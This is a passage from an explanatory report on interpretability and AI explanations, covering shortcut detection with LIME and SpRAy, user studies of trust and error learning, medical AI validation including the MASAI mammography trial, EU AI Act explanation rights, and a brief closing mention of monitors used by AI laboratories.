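SP-LIME gives more importance to features that appear in more explanations, so it tends to leave out features that matter in only a few cases. If all scores are 1, a word that appears in 100 explanations has five times the importance of one that appears in four. The selection helps show what a model usually relies on, but a developer looking for rare failures would need another method.

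### What people learned from the explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the selected explanations on the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". They trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words, and measured how well both versions classified web pages about the same two subjects.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
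|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of how each of two classifiers had judged six posts, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. The worse classifier had the higher held-out accuracy. There were 100 workers for each way of producing and choosing the explanations. Most workers chose correctly with every method, and they did best with SP-LIME.

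Other workers improved the original classifier by choosing words from its explanations to delete. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages. The workers had never seen those pages and removed words that seemed irrelevant to religion.

The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

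| | Before seeing explanations | After seeing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the conditions were favourable. The students had all taken a machine learning course, snow is easy to see, and both errors pointed to it. Nearly half the students had thought of snow without any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

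### Grouping explanations to find shortcuts

SP-LIME is harder to apply to photographs, because patches don't correspond across images the way words do across texts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) instead grouped explanations that looked alike. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The name now refers to models that get the right answer from an irrelevant cue.

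They started with two image classifiers that both recognised horses very accurately on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. They explained single predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. The method repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the output. A heatmap shows these shares as colours.

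The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for one classifier, a neural network. For the other, an older type of model, they highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model's prediction became much weaker, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

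They found this shortcut by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large dataset. Their method for automating the search, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), has four steps.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Use a measure of how well separated the groups are to decide which ones a person should inspect.

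SpRAy found four groups among the older model's horse predictions. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 types of object. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that software had added to make the images square. In aeroplane photographs, this padding was usually plain blue like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

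Grouping explanations reveals more than reading a few of them, because it shows that a pattern recurs and in which images. But a person still has to recognise that a pattern is illegitimate. Hurdles, for example, do appear near horses, and whether a model should use them depends on where people will use the model. The experiments with the tag and the padding also do more than the heatmaps to prove that the models relied on these features.

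### Cues that nobody suspects

In the wolf experiment and the horse photographs, people could see the false cue in the images they inspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can alert users to a false cue when they don't know what to look for. In their example, an engineer doesn't know that the model they received uses a hospital tag to detect arthritis in knee X-rays.

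They built defective models by adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a model defective if more than 85% switched, and clean if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

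They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. For the tag in the hand X-rays, four attribution methods gave these results.

| Comparison | Similarity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Defective model's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 | The methods can confirm a cue that the user already suspects |
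| Clean model's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with a map that marks only the tag | 0.46 to 0.61 | The methods also partly highlight the tag when the model ignores it |
| Defective and clean models' heatmaps of an untagged image | 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods, 0.75 for the fourth | The heatmaps differ, but nothing in them points to a tag |

The second row is a serious problem for anyone who takes a highlighted tag as proof. The third is harder to interpret. On the researchers' scale, 0.35 to 0.39 means weak similarity, so the defect did change most of the heatmaps. But an engineer usually has only one model and can't compare its heatmaps with those of a version without the defect. For the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the user knew about the cue.

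Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some knew about the possible false cues. Besides heatmaps, the study included *concept tests*, which measure how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

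| Explanation | Clean model, users not warned | Clean model, users warned | Defective model, users not warned | Defective model, users warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the defective model without a warning, and only the users of concept tests rejected it with one. This supports the paper's conclusion that explanations don't reliably detect unknown cues, though they were of some use. Among unwarned users, heatmaps and concept tests lowered the defective model's median rating to 3, while the clean model's stayed at 4. These explanations seem to have made people more hesitant about the defective model, but not enough to reject it.

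*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the negative conclusion. It proposes comparing all types of explanation by how well they separate models with a false cue from models without one, again when the cue is unknown. It argues that some explanations may be effective. This is compatible with the user study, since an explanation can contain a trace of the defect that a calculation detects but a person misses. Evidence from text is also mixed, as Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study in which the usefulness of attributions depended on the task and the cue.

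### When cases support a conclusion about the model

SpRAy found the padding even though nobody suspected it, so a user doesn't always need to know the cue in advance. It helped that the researchers examined images that contained the cue. If a fifth of horse photographs have a source tag, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one tagged photograph. If only 1% had the tag, the chance would be about 10%, and reaching 95% would take about 300 photographs.

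An explanation of one case is therefore a good reason to suspect a general problem. To confirm the problem, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the output changes, and to learn how much it matters, they have to count the cases that contain the cue. A set of sensible explanations is much weaker evidence that the model is free of shortcuts. It shows this only if the cases cover the situations the model will meet and the explanations could have revealed the shortcut. For example, heatmaps don't reliably reveal that a model is using a blurred background, so a set of heatmaps that looks clean is little evidence that it isn't.

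### What pathologists want to know before they start

Knowledge of the model can also help with a single case, and some doctors want this knowledge first. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know much more than the reasons for each prediction, including the network's known strengths and limitations, its medical point of view (such as whether it tends to grade cancers severely) and what its developers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

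*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the team tried to provide this information, pathologists didn't know how to turn ordinary performance figures into decisions, partly because they didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of case. They wanted to know how likely a grade of 2 was to be too high, both when they gave it and when the assistant did. A doctor can use such rates without knowing the true grade.

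In a comparison, the model distinguished grades 1 and 2 better than general pathologists did. The training materials therefore advised users who couldn't decide between the two grades to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it was grade 1, because people tend to grade these cases too high. The materials also warned that the model could make errors no human would, such as labeling half of a gland cancerous and the other half healthy, because it had learned visual patterns without any biology.

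Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies with and without the assistant over eight weeks, and 17 completed a questionnaire at the end.

| | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nine pathologists who mentioned the advice | 71% | 78% |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% |

The difference was statistically significant only with the assistant. This suggests that the advice helped, but the researchers made the comparison after the fact. Pathologists who remembered the advice may also have paid more attention to the assistant in general. Nearly half didn't mention the advice despite weekly reminders, which is a practical problem for any hospital that relies on a training session.

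### Which error patterns people can learn

Users who aren't taught where a model fails have to learn it from experience. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this with a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judges whether each is defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the right answer and earn nothing. So accepting paid only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, so they could only do well by learning when Marvin failed.

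In one version, Marvin was wrong about all small circles and right about everything else. One player first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds the player had mostly worked out the pattern, but needed one more mistake to see that colour didn't matter.

Each condition had 25 players. Players earned more when the errors followed one simple rule, such as "red and square", than when the errors followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider.

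How consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule also mattered. If Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule, players still improved with practice, though more slowly. If it was also wrong about 15% of all other objects, they barely improved and made the best choice only about half the time. The payoffs may be partly responsible. For objects outside the rule, accepting an answer that was right 85% of the time earned an average of just 1 cent, so players had little reason to learn when to accept Marvin's answers.

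Bansal, Nushi and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude careless ones. This probably removed some who had tried and failed to find the rule, so the results may overstate how easily people learn. They recommend that developers choosing a model consider how simple and regular its errors are, as well as its accuracy. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an update made a model more accurate but hurt the team's performance, because the new model failed on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

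People find real error patterns harder to learn. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people used an assistant to judge whether videos showed stalled blood vessels. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know, or weren't sure they knew, what kinds of error it made. Most thought it made as many errors on stalled vessels as on flowing ones, even when the researchers had tuned it to make more errors on one than the other. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it.

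This assumption is risky with language models, whose abilities are uneven. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right or wrong answer on one question to its likely success on another. The patterns were consistent enough for software to predict. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people who had seen them succeed trusted them on questions they got wrong.

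### Teaching people a model's weak spots

Researchers have tried to shorten this learning by teaching error patterns directly. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people work through nine selected examples. For each one, they answer or defer to the AI, then see the correct answer, the AI's answer and two similar examples. Last, they write a sentence describing this type of example, to help them decide when to defer in future.

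Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated more of the process. Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group, then makes the description more precise by comparing the group with cases outside it. People then learn the resulting rules. In user studies on recognising objects and answering questions, this training could improve the combined accuracy of people and the AI.

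The method doesn't transfer easily to language models. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that an earlier teaching set-up failed with them. The paper suggests measuring whether people can predict the model's errors, instead of how accurately they answer with its help. This tests the teaching more directly, since someone may correctly expect an error and still not know the right answer. On a benchmark of exam questions, teaching made people better at predicting errors in ten subjects but worse in four. The results may be mixed because people found it hard to tell which questions a described weakness applied to.

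*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends that descriptions of an AI's behavior be short, cover only common or serious errors, and help users decide whether to override the AI and what to do instead. Knowing a weakness can also let people avoid it. In a study described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers made an AI in a strategy game stop attacking under certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that quarter before switching the AI on.

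### Predicting success on a single task

Software called an *assessor* can do a similar job by predicting whether a model will succeed at a task before the model attempts it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built an assessor from descriptions of what each task demands.

1. Write rubrics for 18 general scales, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science.
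2. Have a language model rate how much each task requires of each ability. In *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of these scales, GPT-4o gives ratings from 0 to 5.
3. Run the model under study on many rated tasks, and use its successes and failures to estimate its ability on each scale.
4. Train the assessor to predict success from a task's ratings, with an extra rating for how hard the answer is to guess.
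5. For a new task, compute the ratings and let the assessor predict the chance of success.

For instance, a model might answer 80% of a benchmark correctly but rarely succeed at tasks with a reasoning demand above 3. Someone with a task rated 4 for reasoning should then expect a failure, which they would not expect from the 80% score alone. Zhou and colleagues note that ordinary benchmark scores have had limited success in predicting performance on single tasks, even within the same benchmark. They found that their assessor predicted well whether a model would succeed on new tasks, including tasks from benchmarks and of types that the assessor had not seen.

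Success on unfamiliar tasks is important because an assessor that succeeds only on familiar ones may have learned peculiarities of a dataset, such as a style of question that happens to be hard. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark, provides language models' results on individual questions from popular datasets and tests assessors both on questions like those they learned from and on questions from elsewhere. It scores each language model together with its assessor, since developers can improve either one.

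A less accurate model can be the better choice if its errors are easier to predict. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 tasks right, and its assessor can't predict which ones it will fail. Model B gets 85 right, but its assessor flags 15 tasks, 14 of which B would fail. If people do the flagged tasks themselves, B makes one error in the remaining 85, or about 1.2%. If people do any 15 of A's tasks, A's expected error rate on the rest is still 10%.

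Even a good assessor gives the same prediction for all tasks with the same ratings. It estimates a success rate for a type of task, so it can't predict which of two equally demanding tasks the model will fail. This is a limitation for language models, because a question's wording can matter as well as its demands. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question can change whether the model answers correctly, even though it hardly changes what the question demands. An assessor is therefore most useful for deciding whether to give a model a task. Once the model has answered, people can also examine the answer.

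### Combining the record with the case

A model's record is a sound starting point for judging a case if three conditions hold. The person must be able to place the case in the right group before knowing the answer, the record must come from the same version of the model and from similar cases, and the group must contain enough cases to estimate an error rate. Evidence from the case should then raise or lower that estimate.

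The heartbeat program shows how much the starting point matters. In its test data, at least 98.5% of "normal" labels were right, but as few as 68% of "supraventricular" labels may have been. When physicians were shown similar beats, they accepted 70% of correct labels and 48% of wrong ones. The table combines these figures, using the minimum percentage right for each label and assuming that the acceptance rates were the same for both labels.

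| Program's label | Share right before the physician's check | Share right if the physician accepts it | Share right if the physician doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Supraventricular | 68% | 76% | 55% |

A "normal" label that a physician doubted would still be right far more often than a "supraventricular" label that a physician accepted, because the physician's check was too weak to outweigh the difference in the program's record on the two labels. But these rates are averages over every kind of doubt in the study, from vague unease to a specific medical sign. A physician who sees that the P wave is missing has much stronger evidence against a "normal" label and should act on it, however good the program's record is.

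## Choosing tools for physicians, developers, auditors and people affected by a decision

Choosing an interpretability tool works better when it starts with a decision that somebody has to make. Organisations often start with an available tool and then look for people who might use it. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that many organisations want to give users insight into their models, but that only their own developers use the methods.

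### From a decision to a tool

1. Name the decision. "Understand the program" is too vague to guide a choice, but "decide whether to order another test for this patient" is not.
2. Decide which task it needs. A decision about one case needs a single-prediction check. A decision that will apply to many future cases, such as buying a program, needs a whole-model assessment.
3. Ask what the person knows and can get access to. Knowledge can come from training, practice or life experience. Access includes time, data and the model itself. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights, the numbers fitted in training, which the owners of the most powerful models often keep private.
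4. Choose the tool. It should be able to change the decision, and it needn't be an explanation. A table of error rates or a colleague's opinion may be more useful.
5. Choose the measure of success before introducing the tool. For a single-prediction check, this is usually how many right and wrong outputs people accept. For a whole-model assessment, it is whether the strengths and weaknesses people find also appear in new cases.

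*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, similarly recommends specifying the user, task and decision, then comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. If explanations were introduced along with a better model, they could appear to help even if everyone ignored them. The editorial also recommends measuring time and workload, since physicians have little time to review each heartbeat.

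The table applies the five steps to seven cases.

| Person and decision | Task | Knowledge and access | Tools | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: act on this heartbeat label? | Single-prediction check | Medical training and the patient, but little time | Past accuracy of this label, similar beats, another test | Right and wrong labels accepted, time taken |
| Patient or loan applicant: contest this decision? | Single-prediction check, plus group error rates if they suspect discrimination | Their own circumstances, but almost no access to the model | Main reasons for the decision, the data behind it, review by a person | Wrong decisions reversed, right ones upheld |
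| Developer: what to fix? | Whole-model assessment | Code, data and weights | Slices, explanations of selected failures | Fewer errors on new cases, with no new weaknesses |
| Hospital buyer: adopt the program? | Whole-model assessment | Local patients' records and the seller's documents | Trials, a test on local patients | Missed diagnoses and false alarms compared with current practice |
| Community moderator: let the model enforce a rule? | Whole-model assessment | The community's norms, but often no programming skills | Slices built from example comments, a random sample | Bad comments caught, harmless ones flagged |
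| Regulator: allow this product? | Whole-model assessment | Technical documents and legal powers | Independent tests, incident reports | Required performance reached in every important group |
| AI laboratory: release the model? Block this output? | Both | Full access | Tests before release, monitors during use | Serious problems found before release, harmful outputs caught, harmless ones blocked |

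The loan applicant is in the weakest position. They may notice that the bank recorded the wrong salary, which error rates wouldn't reveal. But to show that the model treats a group unfairly, they would need data on many other applicants, which only the bank has. Even the bank's data are incomplete, because the bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It therefore can't directly count how many refused applicants would have repaid.

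Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. A patient may care less about which part of a heart trace influenced an AI program than about whether the doctor would have recommended the same treatment without the program.

### One person may need both tasks

Before starting to use the heartbeat program, a physician needs to assess the whole model to learn which labels are often wrong. At the bedside, the same physician has to judge a single label. Several months later, the hospital may ask whether to keep the program, and the physician has to judge the whole model again. A moderator who has approved an automatic filter may receive an appeal from someone whose comment it removed. The moderator can't tell from the filter's overall record whether that comment broke a rule.

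Needs can change even if the role and the decision stay the same. Suresh and colleagues note that people become familiar with a model through repeated use. A physician might look at similar beats for every abnormal label in the first week, but later only for the types of label that have proved unreliable.

People in the same role can also need different tools. An auditor inside a company may be able to train a probe on the model's internal activity, while an outside auditor who can only submit inputs has to compare outputs across slices of the data. Either auditor needs a single-prediction check when investigating one customer's complaint.

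Physicians and patients can also help with work that developers usually do. Suresh and colleagues think both may be well placed to report errors they encounter, and Orgad and colleagues add that engineers may learn of failures from a clinician's complaints about unreliable explanations. A button for reporting doubtful labels would be a simple way for a hospital program to collect these reports. They couldn't be used to calculate an error rate, because people report only the mistakes they notice.

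### Which qualities people want in an explanation

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people how important 12 qualities of an explanation are for six purposes. One purpose was capability assessment, the whole-model task of finding out what an AI system can and can't do. Another was decision support, which mostly involves single predictions. A third was auditing a model, for example to check that it complies with the law.

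Liao and colleagues first surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI. Each expert imagined one of five applications: investment advice, loan decisions, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting whether an offender will reoffend. For each purpose, the experts rated all 12 qualities on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important". The second survey covered only investment advice. It recruited 32 online workers, using a filter for people who owned financial assets. The workers first learned what the qualities meant through examples about film recommendations. Liao and colleagues left out the sixth purpose, improving a model, because most of these workers had no experience of it.

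The table gives the average ratings from both surveys combined, for nine of the qualities.

| Quality of the explanation | Capability assessment | Decision support | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Conveys how certain the AI is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Open about its own limitations | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Faithful to how the AI works | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
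| Consistent for similar cases | 4.06 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Tailored to the user | 3.94 | 3.58 | 2.87 |
| Can answer follow-up questions | 3.78 | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| Brief | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |
| Covers everything the AI uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

For decision support, people rated conveying certainty highest, and they cared more about follow-up questions than they did when assessing capability. One expert said that completeness matters more for understanding a whole system, while for a single decision it is very important to know how certain the AI is. For capability assessment, people put more weight on brief explanations tailored to them.

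But these differences are small. Across all 12 qualities, the ratings for capability assessment and decision support differ by an average of only about 0.2 points. Those for capability assessment and auditing differ by about 0.4, although both tasks usually concern the whole model. A newcomer who wants a quick idea of what a system can do will accept an incomplete explanation, but an auditor has to be thorough. The procedure for choosing an explanation therefore has to take into account a person's time and responsibilities as well as their task.

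The experts' ratings didn't vary significantly between applications. This would support choosing tools by decision rather than by industry, but with only seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

Experts and users rated some qualities differently. For decision support, experts rated the ability to answer follow-up questions at 4.29 and users rated it at 3.81. For capability assessment, users rated tailoring at 4.28 and experts rated it at 3.63. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that offers the right explanation without being asked. They also warn that the two groups may have understood these terms differently.

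Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights, so that designers can score a technique for each purpose. They expect explanations by example to score well for decision support and badly for auditing, because examples are easy to understand but cover little of the model. The ratings may be too similar across purposes for this to work well. If examples score 0.8 each for ease of understanding and conveying certainty, 0.4 for consistency and 0.2 for coverage, their weighted average is almost the same for decision support (0.57) and auditing (0.54). Minimum requirements would work better, because an auditor could reject any explanation that covers too little of the model, however easy it is to understand.

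The ratings are also opinions about imagined situations. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with photographs of meals, people preferred one type of explanation but caught more errors with another. Designers can use the survey to decide what to try first, but they still have to test whether their choice helps.

### The dispute over explanations in medicine

Some doctors think explanations should be compulsory in medicine, a position Kundu (2021) takes in *AI in medicine must be explainable*. Supporters hope that explanations will earn the trust of medical staff, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve these goals for decisions about individual patients. They want hospitals to rely instead on rigorous validation,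 using data from both the site where developers built the model and other sites. They also warn against making explanations a condition for using AI in clinics.

The Decoder reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers in a study of saliency maps in clinical AI, said the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. The team suspected that this was partly due to low resolution, because software stretches maps of 14 by 14 values over images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each value then covers a square about 143 pixels wide, so a map can't show which detail inside that square was important.

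Physicians can also mistake an explanation of the model for a fact about the patient. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that they may wrongly assume a feature in the explanation causes the illness. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to very ill patients, a model may associate the drug with death. An explanation that lists the drug as a reason for a high predicted risk would describe the model accurately, but stopping the drug could kill the patient.

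A legal requirement to explain predictions could make these problems more common. Many medical AI products use models that people can't interpret directly. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out that these products would currently have to meet such a requirement with *post hoc* explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues that these methods can't reliably give clinicians the reasons behind a prediction for an individual patient.

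Physicians are responsible for individual patients. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* notes that they may have to base a decision partly on a model's output and still face the legal consequences if it is wrong. Understandably, they want to know more about that output than the model's average accuracy.

A different reply is that the need for explanations depends on the situation. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of the arguments, found authors who think explanations matter more when a decision has more serious consequences or the system acts with less human involvement. Some of them would accept an unexplained system if it brought large benefits that patients couldn't get otherwise, for instance in a region with few specialists.

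Explanations may also reveal biases, according to a commentary summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Can explainable AI defeat the black box problem in medicine?* Validation can miss a shortcut if every test hospital has the same misleading cue, such as a tag on its X-rays, but an explanation might expose the tag. This is a good reason to give explanations to developers and auditors assessing the whole model. Ghassemi and colleagues object to relying on explanations for individual patients, which doesn't rule out this use.

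Accuracy in validation also doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. If physicians ignore an accurate program because they distrust it, a slightly less accurate program they can understand might do more good. A hospital can find out by comparing how patients fare with each program.

Ghassemi and colleagues seem right that hospitals shouldn't treat an explanation as proof that a prediction is correct. The heartbeat study's poor results with highlights support this, but its better results with similar beats suggest that some evidence about a single case can help. Validation can't replace that evidence. A reasonable policy would require validation before adoption, give physicians the error rates for each type of output, and add explanations only if tests show that they help physicians reject wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones.

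### A trial that supports adoption

Swedish researchers validated an AI system for breast cancer screening in MASAI, one of the largest trials of medical AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

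The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
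| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got the all-clear (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.41). The researchers set out to show that AI support wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The result narrowly met this standard, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, and AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

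This is strong evidence for a hospital considering the same system. The trial compared complete workflows, including how radiologists responded to the AI, and followed the women for two years. It also provided results for subgroups. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without. There was no such improvement for cancers that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

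A hospital with a different workflow should be more cautious. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists and the detection rate was about the same. In the other, in Korea, a single radiologist read each mammogram, and AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8%. The review calculates a combined result for all three studies but advises against using it because they addressed different questions.

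Radiologists also can't use the trial to identify which readings are wrong, though its results are a useful starting point. The published rates imply that about 338 women in the AI group had a cancer found at screening and roughly 790 had a false alarm, so a woman whom radiologists called back had about a 30% chance of having cancer. Of the nearly 52,000 women whom they didn't call back, 82 had an interval cancer, or about one in 630.

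The AI's risk score helps only partly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looked back at mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under the MASAI rules, a single radiologist would have read more than half of the mammograms from women with interval cancers. For the newer version 2.1, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. The update made the AI better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found, but not those they had missed.

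### Rights to an explanation and duties of accuracy

European law also treats single decisions and whole systems separately. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers solely automated decisions about people. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. It could therefore help a loan applicant whom a bank employee rejected after looking at a model's score.

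Under the wording reproduced in *EU AI Act*, people have a right to ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness.

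An explanation under Article 86 doesn't have to show that the prediction was right. A bank could truthfully explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's short employment history, even if the applicant would have repaid the loan. The explanation would still be useful if it helped the applicant discover that the bank had the wrong employment dates.

Other parts of the Act concern the whole system. Companies that supply high-risk systems must make them accurate enough for their purpose, document how they work, assess whether they meet the Act's requirements and allow for human oversight. Regulators can use the resulting evidence to decide whether a product is acceptable, but Article 86 doesn't entitle a refused applicant to see it.

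The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) notes that the requirements for documentation, assessment and oversight will still take effect. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

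It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is in Chapter IX and the amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and a system counts as high-risk if it falls under Article 6, as CMS (2026) notes. Article 6 is in the postponed part, so a refused applicant may be unable to use the right before December 2027.

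Two other rules could weaken it in practice. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists a grace period for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. People who don't know that a bank used AI are unlikely to ask about it. Legal 500 points out that high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might therefore not have to explain its decisions under Article 86.

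A patient has even less to rely on. If the Act covers the heartbeat program as a medical device, it isn't an Annex III system, so Article 86 doesn't apply. The patient would depend on the doctor's duty to explain the treatment and on whatever rights the GDPR provides.

Regulators have a different problem because they lack agreed standards for judging whole systems. Two deadlines for the standards on high-risk AI passed in 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By the time of that update, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The others are still in development. Companies that follow them are meant to be able to show that they comply with the Act.

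### Monitors and release decisions at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have full access to their own models, so they can use almost any tool. Before release, they have to decide whether a model is safe enough for its intended users. After release, they use automated systems to decide, often within seconds, whether to block an output or stop an agent. A *monitor* is software that scores single outputs or actions for signs of harm. Its scoring is a version of the single-prediction check in which the question is whether an action is acceptable, and nobody has time to examine most actions by hand.

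A monitor can read a model's outputs or use a probe to read its internal activity. Some interpretability researchers now prioritize practical uses like this. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, one of them explains how their team shifted to work it can test on tasks that represent safety problems in today's models.

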